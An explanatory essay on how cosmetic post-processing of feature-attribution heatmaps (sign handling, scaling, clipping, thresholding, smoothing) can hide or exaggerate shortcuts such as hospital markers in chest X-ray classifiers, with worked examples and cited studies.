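# Cosmetic Post-Processing of Interpretability Displays and the Risk of Misleading Overseers

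## What an attribution display shows and who relies on it

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. For example, a model might give each chest X-ray a score for pneumonia. An attribution method divides that score among the parts of the image. Each part gets a number, called its attribution, which is positive if the part raised the score and negative if it lowered it. These numbers, laid out in the shape of the image, form an attribution map, or saliency map.

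People look at attributions in a display, usually a coloured overlay on the original image, and rarely look at the numbers behind it. To produce the display, somebody has scaled, clipped or smoothed the numbers, or changed the colours. These changes can help a reader see what the numbers contain, but they can also hide a fault in the model or suggest one that isn't there.

Doctors see attribution displays beside a model's diagnosis, and developers use them to look for faults in models and data. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mentions both groups but not auditors or regulators, although an auditor would read the same kind of picture. In medical imaging, the use of these displays for auditing is well established. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* describes one method, Grad-CAM, as a widely used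 tool for auditing what models attend to. The study that introduced *RoentMod*, a model that adds synthetic disease to real chest X-rays, used saliency maps to find the region that most drove each prediction of existing classifiers. Some developers of large language models also cite evidence from inside the model when they decide on a release. The word "overseer" covers anyone who uses a display to judge whether a model is safe, correct or fit for release.

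### How the methods assign the shares

An attribution always involves a comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define it relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of a possible cause of the output. For image classifiers, they suggest a black image. They reason that people assign blame in much the same way, by considering what would have happened without the suspected cause.

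Write $f(x)$ for the model's score on the actual input and $f(x')$ for its score on the baseline. Many methods aim for a property called completeness, which requires the attributions $a_i$ to add up to the difference:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

If an X-ray scores 16 and the black image scores 0, completeness requires the attributions to sum to 16. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats this property as what gives an attribution's size and sign their meaning. With completeness, an attribution of 10 means ten points of the score, not just more than an attribution of 5.

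Two attributions of the same output can divide credit differently, without either being wrong, if they use different baselines. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1. Each input receives half the credit against the baseline (0, 0), but the second input receives all of it against the baseline (1, 0), because only the second input has changed.

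Four methods produce most of the displays that overseers see in image work. The simplest uses the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how quickly the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. They then took the absolute value and, for colour images, kept only the largest value among the colour channels, so their maps don't show whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the score. Gradients can also miss an input that matters. Suppose a model's score rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns the input no importance even though it produced the score.

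Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed to avoid this problem, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score. The method satisfies completeness, and in practice it takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

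Grad-CAM works on a coarser grid. The last convolutional layer of an image network contains a stack of feature maps, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get that map's weight, then takes the weighted sum of the maps. It sets negative values to zero to keep only the evidence in favour of the class, but the remaining values need not add up to the score. For the networks the paper discusses, the result is a grid of 14 × 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, and software has to enlarge the grid before laying it over the image.

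Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Start with none of the input's parts present, add them one at a time, and record how much the score changes as each part arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order of arrival. For $d$ parts, with $v(S)$ as the score when only the parts in the set $S$ are present:

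$$a_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the popular SHAP method on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that within a broad class of additive methods, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the shares account for the whole output, absent parts get nothing, and a part's share never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution. Calculating the values exactly requires scoring all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ parts, which Sarpong and Commey regard as generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts. Software therefore samples the subsets and, for images, treats patches of pixels as the parts.

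Attribution methods can disagree even when each is applied correctly. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The raw map, meaning the map exactly as the method computed it, is therefore not ground truth about the model, but it is still the right thing to compare a display with.

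### From the model to a human judgement

The chain has four steps. The model produces a score, and the attribution method computes a raw map from the model and the input. Display software then turns the raw map into a picture, and a person interprets the picture and makes a decision based on it. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues identify three places in this chain where understanding can fail.

*The model uses different evidence from the human.* In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise five conditions on chest X-rays, then tested them on images with parts blacked out. For every condition, the networks trained on full images did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. A radiology resident found 2 of the 35 conditions present in images with the relevant region removed. A perfectly accurate explanation of such a network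 should still puzzle a doctor.

*The method distorts the model.* The gradient of a flat function, which gives zero credit to the only input, is a clean example.

*The display distorts the numbers.* The model and the method may both be sound, but the picture gives a false impression of the raw map. The harm from cosmetic post-processing occurs at this stage.

Problems with the model are hard to tell apart from problems with the method. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan report that they could think of no empirical test that separated these problems from each other or from artefacts of altering the input, so they turned to axioms. A distorting display is much easier to catch, because anyone who has the raw map of numbers can compare the picture with it without a theory of what happens inside the network.

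A display can pass that comparison without being faithful to the model. Sourget and colleagues also studied a glaucoma classifier whose SHAP maps highlighted the optic disc, where a clinician would look. Further tests suggested that the network might be responding to the disc's size, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Changing the maps' colour scheme could not have revealed this possible reliance on size.

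### What counts as cosmetic post-processing

Cosmetic post-processing is any change someone makes to the raw map, for legibility or appearance, before it is displayed. The term covers both changes that help readers and changes that mislead them. The boundary is a little arbitrary. Grad-CAM discards negative values as part of the method, so that step doesn't count as post-processing, but the same step does count when a designer does it afterwards, even though the reader loses the same information.

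Some processing is unavoidable. As Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, explains, a colour image typically yields several attributions per pixel, one for each colour channel. The software has to merge them into one number, fit that number into a suitable range and map it to a colour. Alber compares several ways of doing this and notes that each one emphasises or hides different properties. *CHiQPM* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classification, contains a typical recipe:

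$$\text{display} = \beta \cdot \text{ColorMap}\!\left(\frac{S}{\max S}\right) + (1-\beta)\cdot \text{image}$$

Here $S$ is the map and $\beta$ sets how strongly the colours cover the image. Dividing by the maximum makes every map use the full range of colours, so a barely active feature looks as vivid as a strongly active one. *CHiQPM* therefore adds a factor that dims the map when the feature is weak.

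*Winsor-CAM* (2025) compares ways of enlarging a coarse map. One keeps the network's real grid visible but looks blocky, while others produce smooth transitions that are more pleasant to look at. The choice can bias a reader's sense of how precise the explanation is.

A display with minimal processing can also mislead. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues displayed Integrated Gradients for a photograph of a fireboat with each pixel's brightness proportional to its attribution. The result looked almost the same as a picture of the top 500 pixels alone, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution magnitude, so most of the explanation was too dark to see.

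Processing can make a heatmap more useful, as a study of hospital X-rays shows. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify the hospital system that an X-ray came from. It was right on 99.95% of the test images from one system, the National Institutes of Health. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right. The researchers had to subtract the mean from each heatmap to make the token stand out, because so much of the image indicated the correct hospital. On average, about 36 of 49 subregions were each enough for a prediction with at least 95% certainty.

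The processing made one real cue visible, but a reader who saw only the processed heatmap might conclude that the network depended on the token alone. Zech and colleagues guard against this misreading by describing the subtraction in their methods, mentioning the normalisation in the caption and reporting the figure for the subregions.

### Two errors an overseer can make

An overseer can miss a real fault in a model, which may let a defective model into a clinic, or see a fault that isn't there, which may keep a sound model out or teach people to distrust the tool. Which error is worse depends on the decision, and changing a display to reduce one can easily increase the other. This trade-off appeared when ophthalmologists compared displays of the same attributions.

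Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues connect this to disuse and misuse, two older ideas from research on automation. A cluttered display leads to disuse, because people stop looking at it. A display tuned to highlight whatever experts already consider important leads to misuse, because it confirms their expectations and hides the cases in which the model works differently. Misuse seems to me the more serious danger for an overseer, because audits are meant to find those cases.

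In the same paper, the display for a retinal image highlighted a notch that is not a sign of eye disease. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues suspect that certain makes of camera had photographed a disproportionate number of certain kinds of case, and that the network had learned to use the notch as a clue. Without that explanation, a doctor could reasonably dismiss the notch as irrelevant, and a designer could reasonably remove the highlighting.

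### A running example in eight cells

The notch would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but is irrelevant to the real task. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background, so it does well only when the car is on a highway.

Hospital markers on X-rays can work in the same way. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so any cue to the hospital was also a cue to the diagnosis. A model can also use both the shortcut and the anatomy. Sourget and colleagues found SHAP maps in which a classifier for enlarged hearts relied on both the heart and a pacemaker.

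A small example with invented numbers shows what each kind of processing does to such a case. A classifier gives a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia, and an attribution method attributes the score across eight cells in a row. Three cells contain a printed hospital marker, one is empty background, and four show lung.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
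| Content | marker | marker | marker | background | lung | lung | lung | lung |
| Raw score | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | −4 | 1 |

The scores sum to 8 for the marker (3 + 3 + 2) and 8 for the lung (10 + 1 − 4 + 1). If the method satisfies completeness and the model outputs zero on the baseline, its output here was 16, and half of that came from the marker. An overseer ought to notice that the model relies on this shortcut as much as on the lung.

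Although the two totals are equal, the marker's comes from three moderate scores of the same sign, while the lung's comes mostly from one large score, partly offset by a negative one. If the display drops the signs, the lung's total rises to 16, twice the marker's. If it instead sets the negative score to zero, as Grad-CAM would, the lung's total is 12. A reader who looks only for the strongest cell will find it in the lung, the region a pneumonia model is supposed to use.

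## Scaling, clipping and thresholding the scores

Before it can colour a map, display software needs rules for how to treat negative scores, which score gets the strongest colour, whether to cap the largest scores and whether to hide the smallest. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on attribution for vision transformers, a family of image networks, gives a typical recipe. It sets negative scores to zero, divides by the 99th percentile, enlarges the map and limits the values to between 0 and 1. Each step has a sensible purpose, but modest changes to such a recipe can make the marker in the eight-cell X-ray disappear or dominate the picture.

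### Positive and negative scores

Write $a_i$ for the raw score of cell $i$ and $s_i$ for the score after the software has dealt with signs. It can keep the signs, drop the negatives or take absolute values:

$$s_i = a_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_i = \max(a_i,0) \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_i = |a_i|$$

The best way to handle negative scores depends on what they mean, which differs between methods. In a plain gradient map, the sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, even though both images show a ball. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The handwritten digits in the MNIST collection are always white,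 so a positive gradient indicates support for the class and the sign is worth keeping.

With Integrated Gradients, a negative score means that the pixel lowered the output, so taking the absolute value presents evidence against the diagnosis as evidence for it. Sundararajan and colleagues say that ignoring the sign is dangerous because it can make displays of two very different networks look alike. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) started a dispute over absolute values in displays of randomised networks and shows its maps both with and without signs.

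In the eight-cell example, taking absolute values gives the lung twice the marker's total. Squaring the scores, which Alber mentions as another way to remove signs from SmoothGrad maps, widens the gap to 118 for the lung and 22 for the marker.

Selvaraju and colleagues argue for dropping negative values in Grad-CAM because those locations probably belong to other categories. Without this step, their maps sometimes covered more than the intended class and located objects less accurately. This is a good reason if the task is to find the dog in a photograph of a dog and a cat. But a doctor reviewing a pneumonia score may also want to know whether any part of the lung counted against the diagnosis, as cell 7 did in the example.

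Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that negative scores usually sit across an edge from positive scores and belong to the same feature, so showing them only adds clutter. Occasionally, however, a whole feature is negative and counts as evidence against the class. They recommend showing experts both signs at first, then hiding the negative scores if they prove mostly redundant. Because wholly negative features appear only occasionally, somebody has to check a fair number of images before concluding that there are none.

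For a colour image, a caption that mentions "absolute values" is still ambiguous, because they can be taken before or after the colour channels are added up. Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, adds up the channels and then takes the absolute value. An example in *Visualizing Results*, from the documentation of the attribution library Zennit, takes absolute values first. A pixel that scores +3 in red and −3 in green therefore comes out as 0 in Captum and 6 in the Zennit example.

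### One scale per image, or one for all

The simplest way to fit the scores into a colour range is to divide by the largest magnitude in the image. The alternative is to divide by a fixed number $M$ for the whole set of images:

$$d_i = \frac{s_i}{\max_j |s_j|} \qquad\text{or}\qquad d_i = \frac{s_i}{M}$$

Per-image scaling makes every picture legible and requires no knowledge of other images. It works well for someone who only wants to know which part of an image mattered most. But multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves the picture unchanged. Suppose a second X-ray has the same pattern of scores as the first, with each score one hundredth as large. Its total is 0.16 instead of 16 and its marker contributes 0.08 instead of 8, yet an overseer would see identical displays, with the marker equally vivid in both.

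Sundararajan and Taly (2018) ran into this problem with their own pictures in *A Note About*. They replaced the parameters of a network trained on handwritten digits with random ones, layer by layer. The sum of the attributions fell towards zero, but the pictures kept their full contrast because the software had scaled each one to run from 0 to 255. They acknowledge that this scaling "destroys the magnitude information", and they print the sum under each picture. Most displays could include the sum with little effort.

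Captum also scales each image separately. If the scaling factor is below 0.00001, Captum warns that the result may be misleading. The warning goes to whoever runs the code, so the person who later sees the picture may never hear of it. The picture also has no colour bar by default.

A common variant, min–max scaling, sends the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$d_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}$$

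Min–max scaling is risky with signed scores because it moves the zero point. Zennit uses it by default, with colours running from blue through white to red, where white is supposed to mean no effect. In the eight-cell example the scores run from −4 to 10, so white falls at their midpoint, 3. Two of the marker cells score exactly 3 and come out pure white, and the only red cell is in the lung. The third marker cell and the empty background turn bluish, as though they had lowered the pneumonia score.

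Zennit's documentation warns that this combination can make an attribution look mostly negative. For signed scores, it generally recommends a symmetric option that maps the range from $-m$ to $m$ onto the colours, where $m$ is the largest magnitude. A score of zero is then always white, and the marker cells in the example turn pale red.

The same scaling can exaggerate differences in a chart of results. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on about 45,000 brain scans. Their overview charts use min–max scaling on each row, so in every task the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however small the gap. They say they wanted to emphasise differences between methods, and they give the unscaled scores in a supplement.

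Using the same scale for every map keeps weak maps looking weak. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a chosen concept appears in an image, estimates a lower and an upper bound for each concept from examples that contain it and from random images. It applies those bounds to every map of that concept and compares the result with ordinary per-image scaling.

With a common scale, one extreme image may set $M$ and leave all the others nearly black. A common scale is also more meaningful for methods that satisfy completeness, such as Integrated Gradients, than for Grad-CAM, where equal colours in two images need not represent equal contributions. For an overseer comparing many images, a sensible compromise is probably to scale each image separately and print its maximum and total scores beside it.

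### Why linear scaling hides most of the evidence

Dividing by the maximum is a linear rule, so a cell with twice the score gets twice the brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues call this correspondence graphical integrity, a standard principle of chart design. They admit that a display can only approximate it, because people don't perceive brightness linearly.

The bigger problem is that attribution scores are heavy-tailed, with a few very high scores and a great many low ones. A region's importance depends on the sum of its pixels' scores, but the display sets each pixel's brightness by its own score relative to the maximum. If one pixel has a score of 25 and a thousand others have a score of 1, then on the usual scale of 0 to 255 the first has a brightness of 255. The others have a brightness of about 10, which looks black, even though they account for 98% of the total score.

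Real maps come close to this. In the fireboat photograph, where the top 500 pixels held 7.7% of the attribution magnitude, Sundararajan and colleagues ranked the positive pixels from highest to lowest and found the pixel at which the running total reached 75%. The brightest pixel scored about 25 times as much, so a linear display would show the 75% pixel at a brightness of about 10. They found the same pattern across 63 images and three attribution methods. A reader would have to see around 150,000 of a million pixels to take in 80% of the magnitude, but the plain display showed only about 500.

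To measure the loss, they introduced the idea of coverage. If $V$ is the set of cells that a reader can see, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i\in V}|a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

The usual way to raise coverage is to clip the top of the range. The designer picks a limit $u$, reduces every higher score to $u$, and scales by $u$ instead of the maximum:

$$d_i = \frac{\min(s_i,\,u)}{u}$$

If the display keeps negative scores, it clips them at $-u$. When Sundararajan and colleagues clipped the fireboat map at the 99th percentile, the ratio between the brightest pixel and the last one needed for 75% coverage fell from 25 to 5. The dimmer pixel's brightness rose to about 50, which readers can distinguish from black. The drawback is that the top 1% of pixels all look equally important. Smilkov and colleagues also chose the 99th percentile, and report that some maps are almost entirely black without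 a cap.

Clipping at the 99th percentile flattens about 10,000 pixels in a million-pixel image but only about two cells on a 14 × 14 grid. Captum uses a different rule and by default clips the top scores that together hold 2% of the total attribution. In the fireboat image, where 500 pixels held 7.7% of the attribution, that 2% lies in at most about 130 pixels. A caption therefore needs to state the clipping rule as well as the percentage.

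A designer can also clip scores without meaning to. Siegel and colleagues multiplied the average maps in one figure of brain lesions by four "for visual clarity". If the colour range stays fixed, this gives every score above a quarter of the range's maximum the same colour.

Clipping the eight-cell example at 3 leaves the marker at 3, 3 and 2 and reduces the strongest lung cell from 10 to 3. The marker is now a solid bright block, while the lung has one bright cell, two faint ones and a negative one. The signed totals are 8 for the marker and 2 for the lung. An overseer would notice the shortcut but might wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses the lung.

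Clipping helps expose this shortcut because the marker's score is spread over several cells. If the shortcut were a small metal token occupying one cell with a score of 10, and the lung evidence were spread over many cells with modest scores, clipping would reduce the shortcut's score and make the lung evidence more prominent.

### Hiding the low scores

Thresholding works at the other end of the range. It removes every score below a limit $\tau$:

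$$t_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i \ge \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Thresholding is meant to make a map easier to read, since people tend to ignore a cluttered one. But in the eight-cell example, a threshold of 5, half the maximum score, leaves only cell 5, which is in the lung. The whole marker disappears, and coverage falls to 10 out of 24, or 42%.

A threshold relative to the maximum also makes one region's visibility depend on another region's scores. If cell 5 scored 6 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 3 and two marker cells would reappear, even though the model's use of the marker hadn't changed.

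A lower threshold can have the opposite effect. To test how well Grad-CAM locates objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected group of pixels. On the eight cells, this rule keeps all three marker cells and one lung cell. The marker cells form the largest group, so the box would surround them and leave out the lung cell, which is the strongest in the image.

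Brain imaging researchers usually hide everything below a significance threshold when they display statistical maps of brain activity. In one example from *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), four quite different sets of possible results, including one that looks like noise, produce exactly the same picture after thresholding. In a second example, leaving out one participant from a group of around 47 cut the number of visible clusters by 25% in one case and raised it by 18% in another.

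In one project, about 70 teams analysed the same brain scans. Their thresholded maps overlapped little, and researchers have widely cited the project as evidence that such analyses are unreliable. But the unthresholded maps of a large group of teams were strongly correlated. Much of the disagreement was about how strong the effects were, and thresholding made it look like a disagreement about where they were.

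Taylor and colleagues recommend fading low scores instead of deleting them. Cells above the threshold stay opaque and get an outline, while each cell below it gets an opacity equal to the square of its score divided by the threshold. In the eight-cell example, a threshold of 5 gives two marker cells an opacity of $(3/5)^2 = 0.36$ and the third an opacity of 0.16. The lung cell stands out and the marker remains visible.

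The recommendation is based on worked examples from brain imaging, so it doesn't show how well people would read a faded attribution map. But the case against deleting scores below a threshold is arguably stronger for attributions, because a threshold at half the maximum doesn't control any error rate, while a significance threshold in brain imaging limits the rate of false positives.

### How the choices combine

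Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe the bottom and top of the display range with a single function. For a score $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$d(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t\le p_0\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-p_0}{p_1-p_0} & p_0<t\le p_1\\[6pt] 1 & t>p_1\end{cases}$$

Raising $p_0$ hides more of the low scores, and lowering $p_1$ clips more of the high ones. If the two are equal, the map becomes a mask in which every pixel is either on or off.

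We can apply this to the eight cells by setting the negative score to zero and dividing every score by 10, which gives the marker cells values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. With $p_0 = 0$ and $p_1 = 0.3$, two marker cells reach full brightness and the third reaches two thirds of it, so the marker dominates the picture. With $p_0 = 0.3$ and $p_1 = 1$, the marker vanishes and only the strongest lung cell remains. Both pictures come from the same scores, and a designer might choose either setting for legibility.

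The table gives the totals that a reader would see under each kind of processing, counting any cell with a non-zero value as visible.

| Processing | Marker | Lung | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, signs kept | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Negatives set to zero | 8 | 12 | 83% |
| Absolute values | 8 | 16 | 100% |
| Clipped at 3, signs kept | 8 | 2 | 100% |
| Absolute values, then clipped at 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
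| Scores below half the maximum hidden | 0 | 10 | 42% |
| Negatives and scores below 15% of the maximum hidden | 8 | 10 | 75% |

High coverage does not guarantee an accurate impression. Taking absolute values keeps every scored cell visible but doubles the lung's total. Combining absolute values with clipping restores the correct balance, but only by luck, because clipping removes exactly the 8 points that the absolute values added to the lung.

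### What five ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues tested some of these choices on five board-certified ophthalmologists. They used retinal photographs that a network had graded for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the eye's blood vessels. In each comparison, the doctors saw two displays of the same Integrated Gradients scores that differed only in their processing.

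Two of the five doctors independently assessed each image. Each doctor first graded the plain photograph on a five-step scale or marked it as ungradeable. The doctor then saw the two displays side by side in random order and chose the one that better supported the evaluation. Doctors could also give reasons, such as one display missing important features or highlighting irrelevant ones.

The first comparison, on 87 images, was between a plain linear display and one that clipped scores at the 95th percentile and hid those below the 30th. The doctors preferred the plain display by roughly 2 to 1, although it missed important features more often. The clipped display more often highlighted features they considered irrelevant. They tended to prefer the clipped display when the plain one had missed something important. Once a display covered the essential features, they saw no benefit in further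 coverage. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that their clipping was probably too aggressive and suggest giving readers a slider.

In the second comparison, on 51 images, the doctors chose between the clipped version and one with outlines around the important regions. They preferred the outlines, again by roughly 2 to 1, even though the outlines missed more features. Missed features were the reason for 31 of the 36 judgements against the outlines. The clean-up before outlining had probably erased some small features. The doctors didn't have time to compare the outlines directly with the plain display.

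The paper also discusses one case of severe disease in which the plain display left out many small haemorrhages. Both ophthalmologists who assessed it preferred the clipped version. This is the opposite of the overall result, so the example alone would mislead a reader.

The study measured doctors' preferences, so it can't show which display leads to better diagnoses or helps anyone catch a faulty model. Sundararajan and colleagues had no ground truth for what a good display looks like, so they used preference instead, and they say that measuring the accuracy of doctors who use the displays would have been better. The sample is also small. Just five people made the 174 judgements in the first comparison, but the error bars are calculated as if every judgement were independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

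The more serious problem for an audit is that a feature can be irrelevant to the disease and still influence the model. A doctor who correctly called the notch in the retinal image irrelevant to the disease would therefore mark down the clipped display, even though it had exposed a possible shortcut. Sundararajan and colleagues recognise that a feature experts dismiss may reveal a flaw in the model, or may be a real sign that humans haven't learned to use. Tuning displays to please experts would encourage the confirmation bias they warn against. To reduce that risk in their own study, they chose a task in which doctors could readily identify all the relevant signs of disease. This makes the doctors' complaints about missed features more credible, but it doesn't make their expectations a good standard for finding shortcuts.

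A larger experiment on the same disease did measure accuracy. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, had nine ophthalmologists read 1,804 images each. They graded patients with the disease correctly 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the model's grades, and 61.5% with the grades and an attribution display, each with a margin of about 5.5 points. In most cases the display gave no benefit over the grades alone, but it did help in some harder cases, such as low-quality images.

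A review, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, notes that doctors were less accurate on patients without the disease when they had the model's assistance. These results suggest that a display can help some readers with some cases. But the experiment varied whether doctors saw a display, not how it was processed, so it does not show whether clipping would have made them more or less accurate.

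### How the display range affects lay readers

Zhao and colleagues varied the processing itself and tested a much larger group of 90 people, 49 recruited through an online platform and 41 from among college students. They assigned 30 people each to masks, contour lines or heatmaps. In each of 60 trials, participants saw one photograph with its main object outlined and nine versions of the same Grad-CAM map that differed only in display range. They selected every version they thought faithfully captured the object, or none.

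The study deliberately used maps that fitted their objects imperfectly, because people obviously accept a perfect fit. Some maps covered at least three quarters of the object, but at least three quarters of their highlighted area lay outside it. Others stayed mostly inside the object but covered no more than a quarter of it. The rest overlapped the object partially.

On average, participants accepted 3.59 of the nine versions of maps that spilled over, compared with 2.41 for maps that fell short. For maps that spilled over, they accepted far more versions shown as contours (4.24) or heatmaps (3.90) than as masks (2.63).

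The type of display had no significant effect on its own, but it mattered more as the fit improved. Zhao and colleagues measured fit as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area they cover together. For every increase of 0.1 in this ratio, participants accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 with heatmaps and 0.44 with masks. This is probably because contours and heatmaps let people discount the fainter regions, while a mask gives every visible pixel the same weight. Participants rated contours as more mentally demanding than heatmaps.

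In the heatmaps, the lower end of the display range had the strongest influence on whether people accepted a version. People favoured the minimum that made the map fit the object. They chose a higher minimum, which trims the map, when it extended past the object, and a lower one, which makes the map look larger, when it covered too little of it. Widening or narrowing the range around the same midpoint made little difference.

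Judging a map by how well it matches an object is reasonable for the participants' task, but it would be a bad way to set up an audit. By that standard, a pneumonia map that covers both the lung and a hospital marker extends too far. Readers may tolerate the extra area, but a designer who follows their preferences would raise the minimum displayed score until the marker disappears. It is unknown whether doctors or auditors would behave the same way. The participants were mostly laypeople, judged only coarse Grad-CAM maps, and chose from nine versions where an overseer would normally see one. They also judged whether the map matched an object, not whether the model used the right evidence.

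Zhao and colleagues turned their results into a prototype for designers. It has a slider for the display range and a bar chart showing the predicted likelihood, at each setting, that people will agree the map matches the object. They stress that the tool doesn't identify a correct setting, which remains the designer's judgement. A designer could use it to avoid settings that readers misjudge, or to find the one that makes a map that includes a shortcut look most convincing.

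## Smoothing, enlarging and cleaning the map

Smoothing, enlarging and region clean-up combine neighbouring cells, so they can put colour where the attribution method found nothing. Clipping and thresholding change each cell's score separately.

Designers use "smoothing" for two operations. One is part of the attribution method, which runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the input and averages the resulting maps. The other blurs the finished map and doesn't involve the model. Both produce softer pictures, and the caption "smoothed map" could refer to either.

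### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, averages inside the method. The software makes $n$ copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

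As $n$ grows, this average approaches the expected gradient over all possible noise. Under mild conditions on $f$, the expectation and the derivative can swap places:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr] = \nabla\, \mathbb E\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr] = \nabla f_\sigma(x)$$

Here $f_\sigma$ is a second model whose score for an image is the average score that the original model, $f$, gives to noisy versions of that image. Sarpong and Commey point out that SmoothGrad estimates the exact gradient of this smoothed model. However, the overseer has to judge $f$.

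A model with one input shows how far the plain gradient and SmoothGrad can differ. Let the score be 0 for negative inputs and equal to the input otherwise. At an input of −0.1, a very small change has no effect, so the gradient is 0. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and some of those copies land above zero, where the gradient is 1. The average is therefore the fraction of copies above zero, which is 16% if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 46% if $\sigma$ is 1. Each value is correct for the model smoothed with that $\sigma$, so a reader who doesn't know $\sigma$ can't tell which smoothed model the map describes.

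Noise can also hide a faint sign. If $\sigma$ is 20% of the brightness range, a small spot that differs from its surroundings by 5% is hard to see in any of the noisy copies. The smoothed model may barely respond to the spot even if the original model depends on it.

The derivation holds only if the software keeps the gradients' signs. Some versions of SmoothGrad take the absolute value of each gradient before averaging. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1. Sarpong and Commey note that the absolute version is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

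The noise level $\sigma$ matters much more than the number of copies, because it determines what the software is estimating. More copies reduce the sampling error in that estimate. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies. They chose noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range by looking at the results, and found that the best level depended on the image.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, found another problem with the 20% level. In a test on 1,000 photographs, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the range a real image can have. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, based on how far its value is from the nearer end of the range. At the setting they recommend, a mid-grey pixel gets noise of about 22% of the range and a pure white pixel gets none. On an X-ray with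 a white printed marker, the lung would get much more noise than the marker. Mucsányi and colleagues describe another version that keeps every noisy copy within the valid range, so two programs that both run "SmoothGrad at 20%" can compute different maps.

### Blurring the finished map

A blur replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it:

$$b_i = \sum_j w_j\, a_{i+j}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

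The blur's formula contains the map $a$ and the weights $w$, but not the model, so a blur can't distinguish a meaningless speckle from a small feature that decided the output. A blur averages many pixels' scores for a single image, while SmoothGrad averages one pixel's gradient over many similar images.

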